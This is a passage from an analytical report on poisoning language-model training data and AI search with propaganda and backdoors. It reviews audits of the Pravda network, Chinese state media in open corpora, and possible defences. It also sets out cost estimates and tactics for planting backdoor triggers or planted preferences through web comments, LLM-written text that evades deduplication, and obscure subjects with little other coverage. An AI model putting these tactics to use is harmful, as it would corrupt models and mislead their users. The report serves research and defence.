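The harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but without the trigger they no longer formed a backdoor. Having a model rewrite the text is effective against secret strings because good prose doesn't need them. Claims are likely to survive, since a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning.

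This reverses the apparent advantage of a backdoor over propaganda. If a developer rewrote the whole corpus, getting 250 planted claims into it would take about 290,000 page attempts instead of 190,000. Getting 250 gibberish backdoors into it would take about 16 million, assuming that gibberish comments passed the earlier steps as often as claims did. Rewriting could also make propaganda harder to find by turning a clumsy comment into a neutral-sounding encyclopedia sentence.

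Rewriting might still weaken the effect on a finished assistant. Only 34.3% of the rewritten pages kept the planted claim's question-and-answer format, and claims without that format had almost no lasting effect on Graf and colleagues' larger models.

Rewriting can also bring public comments into later stages of training. For the midtraining of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini turn Reddit posts and their replies into multiple-choice questions. They used only forums on academic subjects, but a false claim in a reply could in principle be marked as the correct answer. They did not test how often this happens.

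A developer can ask the rewriting model to remove harmful content as well as improve the prose. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes this as a defence for training prompts, and gives the model similar harmless examples so that it doesn't rely only on its own knowledge. This could help with requests for dangerous information, which tend to look different from harmless ones. It may help less with territorial disputes, because a sentence supporting one country's claim to an island looks much like a sentence supporting the other country's claim.

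### Defences for developers and websites

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers either remove comments before extracting a page's text or filter them separately from the rest of the page. This would be easy to try, since Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation lists a setting for whether comment sections count as main content, and Trafilatura, the extractor behind FineWeb, has an option to include or exclude them. If the software recognised comments reliably, removing them would keep planted ones out, much as separate frames keep out advertisements. It would also discard useful explanations and arguments, a drawback for developers who value text like that on Reddit.

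Another proposal is to give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account. This would preserve more text than removing every comment, but would penalise small blogs for a setting their owners may never have thought about. Developers could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are honest, so this would be more useful for choosing which comments to inspect than which to delete.

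Websites can require accounts, limit how often each visitor posts, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. In the team's data, 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so stricter default settings in WordPress could protect a large part of the web at once. Site owners already have a reason to adopt these measures because their readers dislike spam.

Graf and colleagues did not test any of these defences. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend checking where text comes from and whether it is correct, since existing filters mainly judge its form. Political claims often have no agreed answer, so checking their source is more practical than checking whether they are correct.

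Measures aimed at comments would not stop propaganda published as ordinary articles on its authors' own websites, where they need no one's permission to post and no moderator will delete the text before it is crawled. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that such material is already in Common Crawl.

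## What existing propaganda shows

Governments publish far more political text than any experimenter has planted, and crawlers have been copying it for years. DFRLab found articles from the Russian Pravda network in Common Crawl, which shows that developers could train on such text, but not that it has changed a model. To look for a change, auditors asked chatbots about false stories the network had spread, and social scientists traced Chinese state media from training corpora to models' answers. The audits are better known, but they reveal less about training because the chatbots could search the web.

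### Learning a text or looking it up

A chatbot may repeat a planted claim because the model learned it in training or because it just found the claim online. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most recent models come with retrieval-augmented generation. Such a model can repeat a claim it never learned in training.

Getting a model to repeat a claim it looks up probably takes far fewer planted pages than getting it to learn the claim in training. But the effect on lookups ends when those pages disappear, while a claim learned in training lasts until the developer trains a new model.

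In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested how far retrieved articles can shift a model's answers without any change to its parameters. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and gave them articles from the claimants' state media. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the model was given. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of the 16 combinations of model and source material, and rose in only two.

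Auditors usually test chatbots as the public uses them, with web search on, so they can't tell from these tests whether an answer came from the model's training data or from search results. They could find out by asking again with search turned off.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, consists of about 150 websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials rather than writing its own. Few people seem to read it. One of its sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder.

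In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, had told a conference of Russian officials that promoting Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

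The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, appears to be a daily rate multiplied by 365. The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian website, reports that the American Sunlight Project found more than 10,000 articles a day and considered this an underestimate, because its sample left out some of the most active sites. The number of distinct texts is unknown and must be much smaller, since the network translates the same material into many languages.

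The network publishes 10,000 articles a day, or 250 every 36 minutes. If any 250 documents could redirect any model, chatbots would already repeat Moscow's account of the war. This comparison is rough because nobody has published how many of these articles pass developers' filters.

The network's claims can also reach models through Wikipedia. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, DFRLab found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites. A claim that enters an article this way can stay there through several snapshots of Wikipedia.

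### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the best-known audit in March 2025. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a critical follow-up in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts on 22 April 2025. Each chatbot received every prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers.

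The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, took a third approach in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) by counting how often chatbots cited Russian sources. The Insider reports the study's results.

| Audit | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeats a false claim from the network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supports a false claim | 5% |
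| Alyukov and colleagues | Cites a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, all prompts | Cites a source linked to the Russian state or its disinformation | 18% |
| The same, neutral prompts | As above | 11% |
| The same, manipulative prompts | As above | 24% |

Question wording probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figures, loaded wording can more than double the citation rate.

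Alyukov and colleagues also used three prompts about false claims that major news organisations had already debunked. A search on those subjects finds plenty of corrections.

The scoring method seems to matter less. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim while flagging it as disinformation. In a similar 2024 NewsGuard audit, with results reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of 570 answers stated a falsehood outright and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Leaving out those 29 lowers the rate from 31.75% to 26.7%, still far above 5%.

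The choice of chatbots also affects the average. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the share of false answers in a later NewsGuard audit ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, neither of which Alyukov and colleagues tested.

The study attributes the citations it found to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were responses to narrow questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. Only four used the site to support a false claim, and most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign.

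This is good evidence that people seldom encounter Pravda's claims unless they ask about something obscure. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because someone trying to manipulate chatbots would have good reason to publish on subjects nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

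Their results are also consistent with the chatbots having learned false claims in training. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the study's 21 such answers, but almost all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot. Most of the false answers therefore didn't rely on a Pravda link. The chatbots could have found the claims on other sites, invented them or learned them in training. Alyukov and colleagues consider invention unlikely because several chatbots gave similar false answers to the same questions.

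For some of NewsGuard's cases, the dates suggest that chatbots found the stories through web search rather than learning them in training. The 15 stories circulated between April 2022 and February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March 2025. A developer could hardly have crawled a story from February, trained a model on it and released the model by then. Sadeghi also blamed real-time search when NewsGuard's later audit found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier.

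The Alliance for Securing Democracy nevertheless describes the network's articles as part of the training data of major chatbots, though the audit did not test whether they were. It also writes that the chatbots echoed at least 207 false claims, but that is the total NewsGuard attributed to the network, and the audit used only 15 of them.

### State media in open corpora

For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

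About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. The share for football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues note that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. That ratio compares copied text from anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. When they searched the same way for text copied from Wikipedia, the ratio was 12 to one.

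Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of them in the corpus. This may also explain why Li, Haider and colleagues, who counted pages by web address, found that state media made up just 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another open corpus. Taking 12% of 1.64% also gives about 0.2%, though the match is partly luck because the corpora and lists of sites differ.

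Li, Haider and colleagues found 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, counting some articles more than once because several crawls had copied them. State media of all countries made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. But within state media, the share from outlets under state editorial control grew from 39% to 93%, while the share from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC shrank. The controlled outlets' share rose sharply after 2024, mainly because independent publishers began to block crawlers.

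A government benefits when opposing text is missing from the training data, as well as when favorable text is added. In the earlier fishing dispute example, removing 67 of the 400 documents, all from one side, would shift the balance as much as adding 100 to the other. China's censors can delete opposing articles, and Western publishers who block crawlers keep their own articles out of the data, but an outsider posting comments can only add text.

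State media make up a much larger share of FineWeb-2 in languages with little online text. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 6.8% of the Khmer. The outlets counted come from more than one side. They include independent broadcasters, and the list that Li, Haider and colleagues used also classes the US-funded Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as state-controlled.

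Companies rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for memorised text by giving each one the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of the Chinese state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests the models had probably trained on the text, though a model can memorise a phrase without its answers reflecting the phrase's view.

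### What 6,400 articles changed

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open Meta model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training data. They used up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one kind, either scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar subjects, or ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned the model on English instructions and asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining. If the documents had made no difference, about half the answers would have been judged more favourable.

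After 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80%. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China's socialist system a form of democracy.

This is the closest anyone has come to counting how many real propaganda documents it takes to shift a model's outputs. The shift appeared across many political questions, whereas the text Graf and colleagues planted concerned one pair of companies at a time. It also persisted after fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning was in English and the questions were in Chinese.

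An outsider might need more or fewer than 6,400 articles. The researchers first tested the model after it had trained on that many, so fewer might have been enough. But the conditions favoured the propaganda. No clean text diluted it, and it came after the original pretraining, when text tends to have more influence. The model also knew little Chinese, so it had learned few competing views in that language. Because the researchers never mixed the articles with varying amounts of other text, the experiment can't show whether the number of articles or their share of the training text mattered.

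The 80% figure also measures how often the answers became more favourable, not how much more favourable they became. A model that moved from harsh to mild criticism on every question would score 100%.

CulturaX contains more than 480 times the 6,400 matching documents used in this experiment, but they are scattered among 189 million Chinese documents. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

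### The same question in two languages

In the experiment, the scripted articles had the largest effect on answers in Chinese and a smaller effect on answers in Japanese and Korean, which share some characters or tokens with Chinese. If state media have influenced commercial models in the same way, those models' answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

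Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each came from, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable one. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

With a language model as judge, the gap was wider in the larger models: 84.0% for GPT-4o versus 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus versus 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. The gap also appeared with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

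The researchers then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when asked in that country's language rather than in English. This pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in those languages, so the models weren't simply more positive about everything.

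These comparisons can't separate the effect of propaganda from other differences between languages. People writing in Chinese may view their government more favourably for reasons other than state media, and censorship removes criticism without adding any documents. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that influence from state media best explains all the results together.

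Newer models show the same pattern, according to a post on the website of Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors. When the tests were repeated in 2026, every model still favoured the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases from memory.

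### Activists who want to make models worse

Opponents of AI have taken up data poisoning as protest. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that calls on people to publish false or corrupted material to make future models too unreliable to use. The article reported no measured effect on any model.

The activists would find it hard to make ChatGPT useless, because damage to a model's overall quality depends largely on the share of poisoned text in its training data. A few hundred documents would do little. The clearest trace of such protest in a released corpus is still a single page from the Nepenthes crawler trap, found in FineWeb. A coordinated group could more plausibly plant a rare trigger or a false claim about an obscure subject, but neither would make the model useless.

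### No confirmed political backdoor

As of October 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of an outsider planting a political backdoor in a deployed model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger, and most companies do not let outsiders inspect their training data or their models' parameters.

A visible political slant is hard to trace to training data because it has many possible causes. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their prompts. State media in the training data, Chinese regulation and the company's own post-training could all have contributed. When xAI's chatbot Grok began steering conversations towards a particular political topic in 2025, outsiders learned the cause because the company acknowledged a change to its software.

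A developer could measure the influence of state media by training two small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the state text, and comparing their answers after identical post-training. Li, Haider and colleagues have released the state media pages they collected from FineWeb, so the official pages would be easy to remove. Removing the copies on other websites would require the kind of text matching Waight and colleagues used.

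## What ideological manipulation would cost an outsider

A government with its own newspapers can publish its views for years and wait for crawlers to copy them, but an outsider without newspapers would have to plant text page by page. Nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost to shift a model's politics this way. Existing measurements do allow rough cost estimates for two narrower goals, planting a hidden trigger and making a model prefer one company over another.

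### The cost model

Suppose an outsider needs *n* poisoned texts in a training corpus, and each attempt to plant one has a probability *p* of ending up there. These are the poison count and the inclusion probability. The number of attempts, or placements, is

placements = *n* / *p*.

If a placement costs *c* on average and the writing costs *w* in total, then

cost = (*n* / *p*) × *c* + *w*.

This covers only getting text into a corpus. Post-training may then remove the effect, however much the outsider has spent.

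For web comments, Graf and colleagues put *p* at 0.13% in their simulation, counting each page tried as a placement. Most placements cost almost nothing, because 96.6% of pages have no comments and the outsider can move on. If a person takes a minute to post a comment and earns $15 an hour, each comment costs 25 cents, which averages 0.85 cents per page tried. Software would be cheaper, and Graf and colleagues expect an outsider to use it.

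In their medical study, Alber and colleagues generated 2,000 false articles for about $5, or a quarter of a cent each. Writing a comment would cost less because it is much shorter than an article.

| | Gibberish backdoor in a base model | Preference for one company in a small base model | General political leaning in a deployed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts needed | 250 (measured, with longer texts) | 5,200 (260,000 tokens measured, 50 per comment assumed) | Unknown |
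| Inclusion probability | 0.13% (measured in a simulation) | 0.13% (measured in a simulation) | Unknown |
| Pages tried | 190,000 | 4 million | No estimate |
| Comments posted | 6,500 | 136,000 | No estimate |
| Posting, at 25 cents each (assumed) | $1,600 | $34,000 | No estimate |
| Writing, at a quarter of a cent each (measured for articles) | $16 | $340 | No estimate |
| Effect after post-training | Unknown | 5.5 of 9.5 points remain (measured) | Unknown |

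### A backdoor for $1,600

The $1,600 estimate is probably too low, because comments are much shorter than the documents in the original experiment. Matching the experiment's amount of text would take about 8,400 comments in the corpus and cost about $55,000. Moderators would also delete many comments made of random characters. If they deleted nine in ten before a crawler collected them, both cost estimates would rise tenfold.

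An outsider could instead publish on their own website, where pages can be as long as the original documents and no moderator removes them. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 8.7% of ordinary web pages passed a reproduction of the FineWeb filters. At that rate, getting 250 pages through would take about 2,900 crawled pages. The web address would be a minor expense, judging by the $60 domain purchases in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which used Google Domains prices from July 2023. But no one has measured how likely a crawler is to copy 2,900 pages from a little-known site, and a developer could remove them all at once by blocklisting the site.

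By either route, the money buys a base model that writes gibberish after a secret string. Whether this backdoor would survive the post-training that turns the model into a finished assistant is unknown. If the chance of survival were one in ten, the average cost of a working backdoor would be ten times higher. The cost may be higher still, because this estimate treats each campaign as an independent try, and post-training that removed one backdoor would probably remove the next.

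### Ten points on one question

Graf and colleagues' smallest model moved 9.5 points towards the promoted company after training on the equivalent of 5,200 comments. To get that many into a corpus, an outsider would have to try about 4 million pages and post 136,000 comments, which would cost roughly $34,000 at the assumed price.

Fine-tuning would then remove much of that preference, and more of it in larger models. In the 709-million-parameter model, a similar amount of poison, which would cost about $37,000 in comments, left a preference of only 1.5 points. A hundred times as much poison, which would cost about $3.7 million, left 0.9 points. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't suggest that an outsider could overcome fine-tuning by buying more copies of the same texts.

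The preferences that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted did survive post-training, with about a million poisoned tokens per comparison. If comments worked as well as the dialogues the researchers planted, an outsider would need to get 20,000 of them into the corpus. To do that, the outsider would have to try to post on 15 million pages and spend about $130,000, all for one claim about one pair of products or facts.

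A political campaign would usually want more than one comparison. If each of 20 talking points about a border dispute needed its own 5,200 comments, poisoning the small base model would cost about $680,000. The cost might be lower, because training on one claim may also shift the model's outputs on related claims, or higher, because the corpus already contains articles taking the other side.

### No honest price for a general leaning

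Estimating the cost of giving a commercial assistant a general political leaning requires the number of poisoned documents needed, the probability that they pass that company's filters, and a survival rate. None of these has been measured, and substituting the nearest available numbers leaves the cost highly uncertain.

The number of poisoned documents needed might be as low as 6,400, the number of scripted articles that made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government, although the researchers trained on them with no other text mixed in. It might be as high as a million, the number needed to move a subject with four million existing documents from an even split to 60% in favour of one side, if a model's outputs simply follow the balance of its training text. The probability that a document is included ranges from about 0.37% with the public filters for C4 to 0.005% with those for DCLM-Baseline.

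Combining the favourable values gives 1.7 million pages and about $15,000. Combining the unfavourable ones gives $170 million and 20 billion pages, far more than the roughly 3 billion in Common Crawl's autumn 2022 crawl. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 11,000, and neither accounts for post-training. To quote a single price for turning a frontier model conservative or socialist, someone has to choose most of the inputs themselves.

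### If an input is wrong by a factor of ten

The number of pages is proportional to the poison count and inversely proportional to the inclusion probability. The table shows the number of pages tried and the cost of posting them, again assuming a price of 0.85 cents per page.

| Texts needed | Inclusion probability 1.3% | 0.13% | 0.013% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 19,000 pages, $160 | 190,000 pages, $1,600 | 1.9 million pages, $16,000 |
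| 2,500 | 190,000 pages, $1,600 | 1.9 million pages, $16,000 | 19 million pages, $160,000 |
| 5,200 | 400,000 pages, $3,400 | 4 million pages, $34,000 | 40 million pages, $340,000 |
| 52,000 | 4 million pages, $34,000 | 40 million pages, $340,000 | 400 million pages, $3.4 million |

The right-hand column is more plausible than the left. For comments on pages chosen at random, a probability of 1.3% would require filters that pass more than half of all pages, but C4, the most permissive pipeline that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested, passed 15.3%. Stricter filters, or spam protection that blocks nine comments in ten, would be enough to lower the probability to 0.013%. Graf and colleagues also allow for a lower probability than they measured, and estimate that 250 poisoned pages would take between 100,000 and one million page attempts.

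Writing the text adds little to any of these totals. In the comment scenarios, it costs about 1% as much as posting, and it would become the larger expense only if posting cost less than a quarter of a cent per comment. A language model can write the 136,000 comments for about $340. Before language models, writing was the larger expense. If a person took five minutes to write each comment at the same wage, the writing would cost $170,000, five times as much as the posting.

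Using a language model to write the poisoned text also helps an outsider evade deduplication. Graf and colleagues note that a model could produce large numbers of comments that do not repeat one another, so a developer who deletes recurring passages would catch fewer of them. An outsider writing by hand would be tempted to paste the same few texts in many places.

### Delay, guesswork and exposure

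The formula leaves out some of what an outsider would need, including time. Planted text takes months at best to reach a released model, and sometimes years. An outsider trying to influence an election might have to choose a message before knowing the candidates, and a claim about this week's news would be out of date by the time anyone asked the model about it.

The outsider also gets very little feedback. Companies do not announce which pages they trained on, so the only test is to question the finished model. Suppose that planted text has raised the share of answers taking one side from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the outsider would need nearly 400 answers from the poisoned model and as many from an otherwise identical clean one. No such clean model exists, and if the outsider compares the new model with its predecessor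 instead, any change could come from new web text or different post-training.

Someone planting text for a future model has to commit to the wording without knowing whether it works, whereas an outsider advertising to people can drop a slogan that fails and try another the next day. Public filtering tools are a poor substitute for this feedback. Using them did little to improve the planted text's survival in Graf and colleagues' tests, and a company's private filters may work differently.

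Planting text also leaves evidence. Comments have to be public for a crawler to copy them, and Common Crawl keeps its archives, so years later an investigator could search for the same claim on thousands of unrelated pages. Anthropic considers data poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned text first, while the developer can inspect both the dataset and the trained model afterwards. A developer who recognised a campaign could remove its text from every later corpus, but Graf and colleagues warn that a model already trained on that text may have to be retrained from scratch.

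### Publishing for chatbots that search the web

An outsider who targets web search instead of training avoids most of these difficulties. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a nonexistent championship in South Dakota. His *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes the result as a way to make chatbots tell lies. According to Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the claim within 24 hours, but Claude did not. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots must have found the article through search, since no developer trains and releases a model in a day.

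The same formula gives a very different answer here. Germain wrote one poisoned page in 20 minutes and could check the result the next day by asking a model. His page didn't have to pass a filter to enter a training corpus, and its effect didn't have to survive post-training.

He also had no competition, because no other website ranks journalists by hot dogs eaten. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports a broader test in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week, but planted text on other topics mostly failed to appear. This agrees with what Alyukov and colleagues found about data voids, and twenty minutes of writing would not be enough to change what a chatbot finds about a widely covered topic like abortion.

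Political clients are already paying for this kind of influence. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Israeli government hired an American firm, Clock Tower X, under a $6 million contract that includes websites meant to produce "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Only part of the money is for influencing chatbots, because the contract also covers videos, podcasts and social media for young audiences, with a target of 50 million impressions a month. Responsible Statecraft describes the websites as a way to influence models trained on web text. But the contract also pays for monthly search engine optimisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war*, and it ran for only about three and a half months. Both facts suggest that web search was a more realistic target than training data. The firm's head, Brad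 Parscale, confirmed to the newspaper that he was using the sites to influence ChatGPT and Claude, and defended the work as transparent. None of these reports measures whether any chatbot's answers changed.

The contract became public because American law requires people who work for foreign governments to register. Sludge (2025) dates Parscale's registration to 18 September 2025, and the contract ran to the end of that year. Poulson counts roughly 100 further filings by the firm and reports that the contract later grew (*Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*). A campaign that obeys the law may therefore reveal its client, budget and intentions while it is still running, though hiding them risks a larger scandal if discovered.

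Companies can also remove pages from their search results. After the BBC's reporting, Google clarified in its spam policies that manipulating AI answers is prohibited, according to India TV's *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*. In June 2026, OpenAI permanently removed a group of counterfeit shopping sites from ChatGPT's search index after a consumer service reported them, according to Shah's *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (2026). An outsider who relies on search must keep replacing pages as companies remove them, which can add continuing costs to a low initial price.

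### How far the barrier has fallen

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant while a larger corpus offers more places to plant them. They write in their Oxford announcement that attackers may need only "a small, fixed amount" of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues add that an outsider could use automated commenting to try the necessary number of pages.

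The cost model estimates that poisoning 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens with comments would require getting 110 million comments into the corpus. An attacker would have to try about 85 billion pages, more than a single crawl contains, at a cost of some $720 million. The cost would fall to $55,000 if the 420,000 tokens that worked in the 250-document experiment were still enough in a corpus this size, which is 21 times larger than any in the experiment. An individual could afford $55,000, whereas even a government would struggle to afford $720 million.

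A larger corpus doesn't necessarily make the attack cheaper. In the formula, corpus size affects the cost only if it changes the poison count, the inclusion probability or the price of posting. More web pages would help an outsider who had run out of places to comment, but there is no such shortage. If the shares that Graf and colleagues measured also hold for Common Crawl's autumn 2022 crawl, about 24 million of its pages let strangers comment without an account. For a backdoor, the near-constant poison count means that corpus growth no longer protects a model, but it doesn't show that growth makes the model more vulnerable.

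The opposing view is that broad persuasion remains expensive because post-training weakens planted opinions and other text contradicts them. No single paper makes the whole argument. Anthropic makes part of it, saying that attackers have mainly been limited by access to training data and must also design attacks that resist post-training. But it also says that creating 250 malicious documents is trivial compared with creating millions, and that this makes poisoning far more accessible. Graf and colleagues regard comment poisoning as a practical threat, but their fine-tuning results are among the best evidence that a planted preference fades. For chatbots that search the web, Alyukov and colleagues argue that propaganda gets through mostly where reliable sources have published little.

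The two views are compatible if they concern different goals. A small group trying to sabotage a model with a secret string has good reason to think the near-constant number of poisoned documents lowers the barrier, provided the backdoor survives post-training. That finding would help much less if the group wanted a popular assistant to favour its party on taxes, policing and immigration, because the number was measured for a behaviour that ordinary text never contradicts.

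A small actor would have the best chance with a narrow political claim about an obscure subject, such as the ownership of a little-known island or the record of a local politician, especially in a language with little text online. Few documents would compete with the claim, so a campaign costing some tens of thousands of dollars might be enough to plant it. Post-training might still remove it, and a developer who works mainly in English would be less likely to notice whether it did. Researchers have not yet tested a political claim under these conditions.
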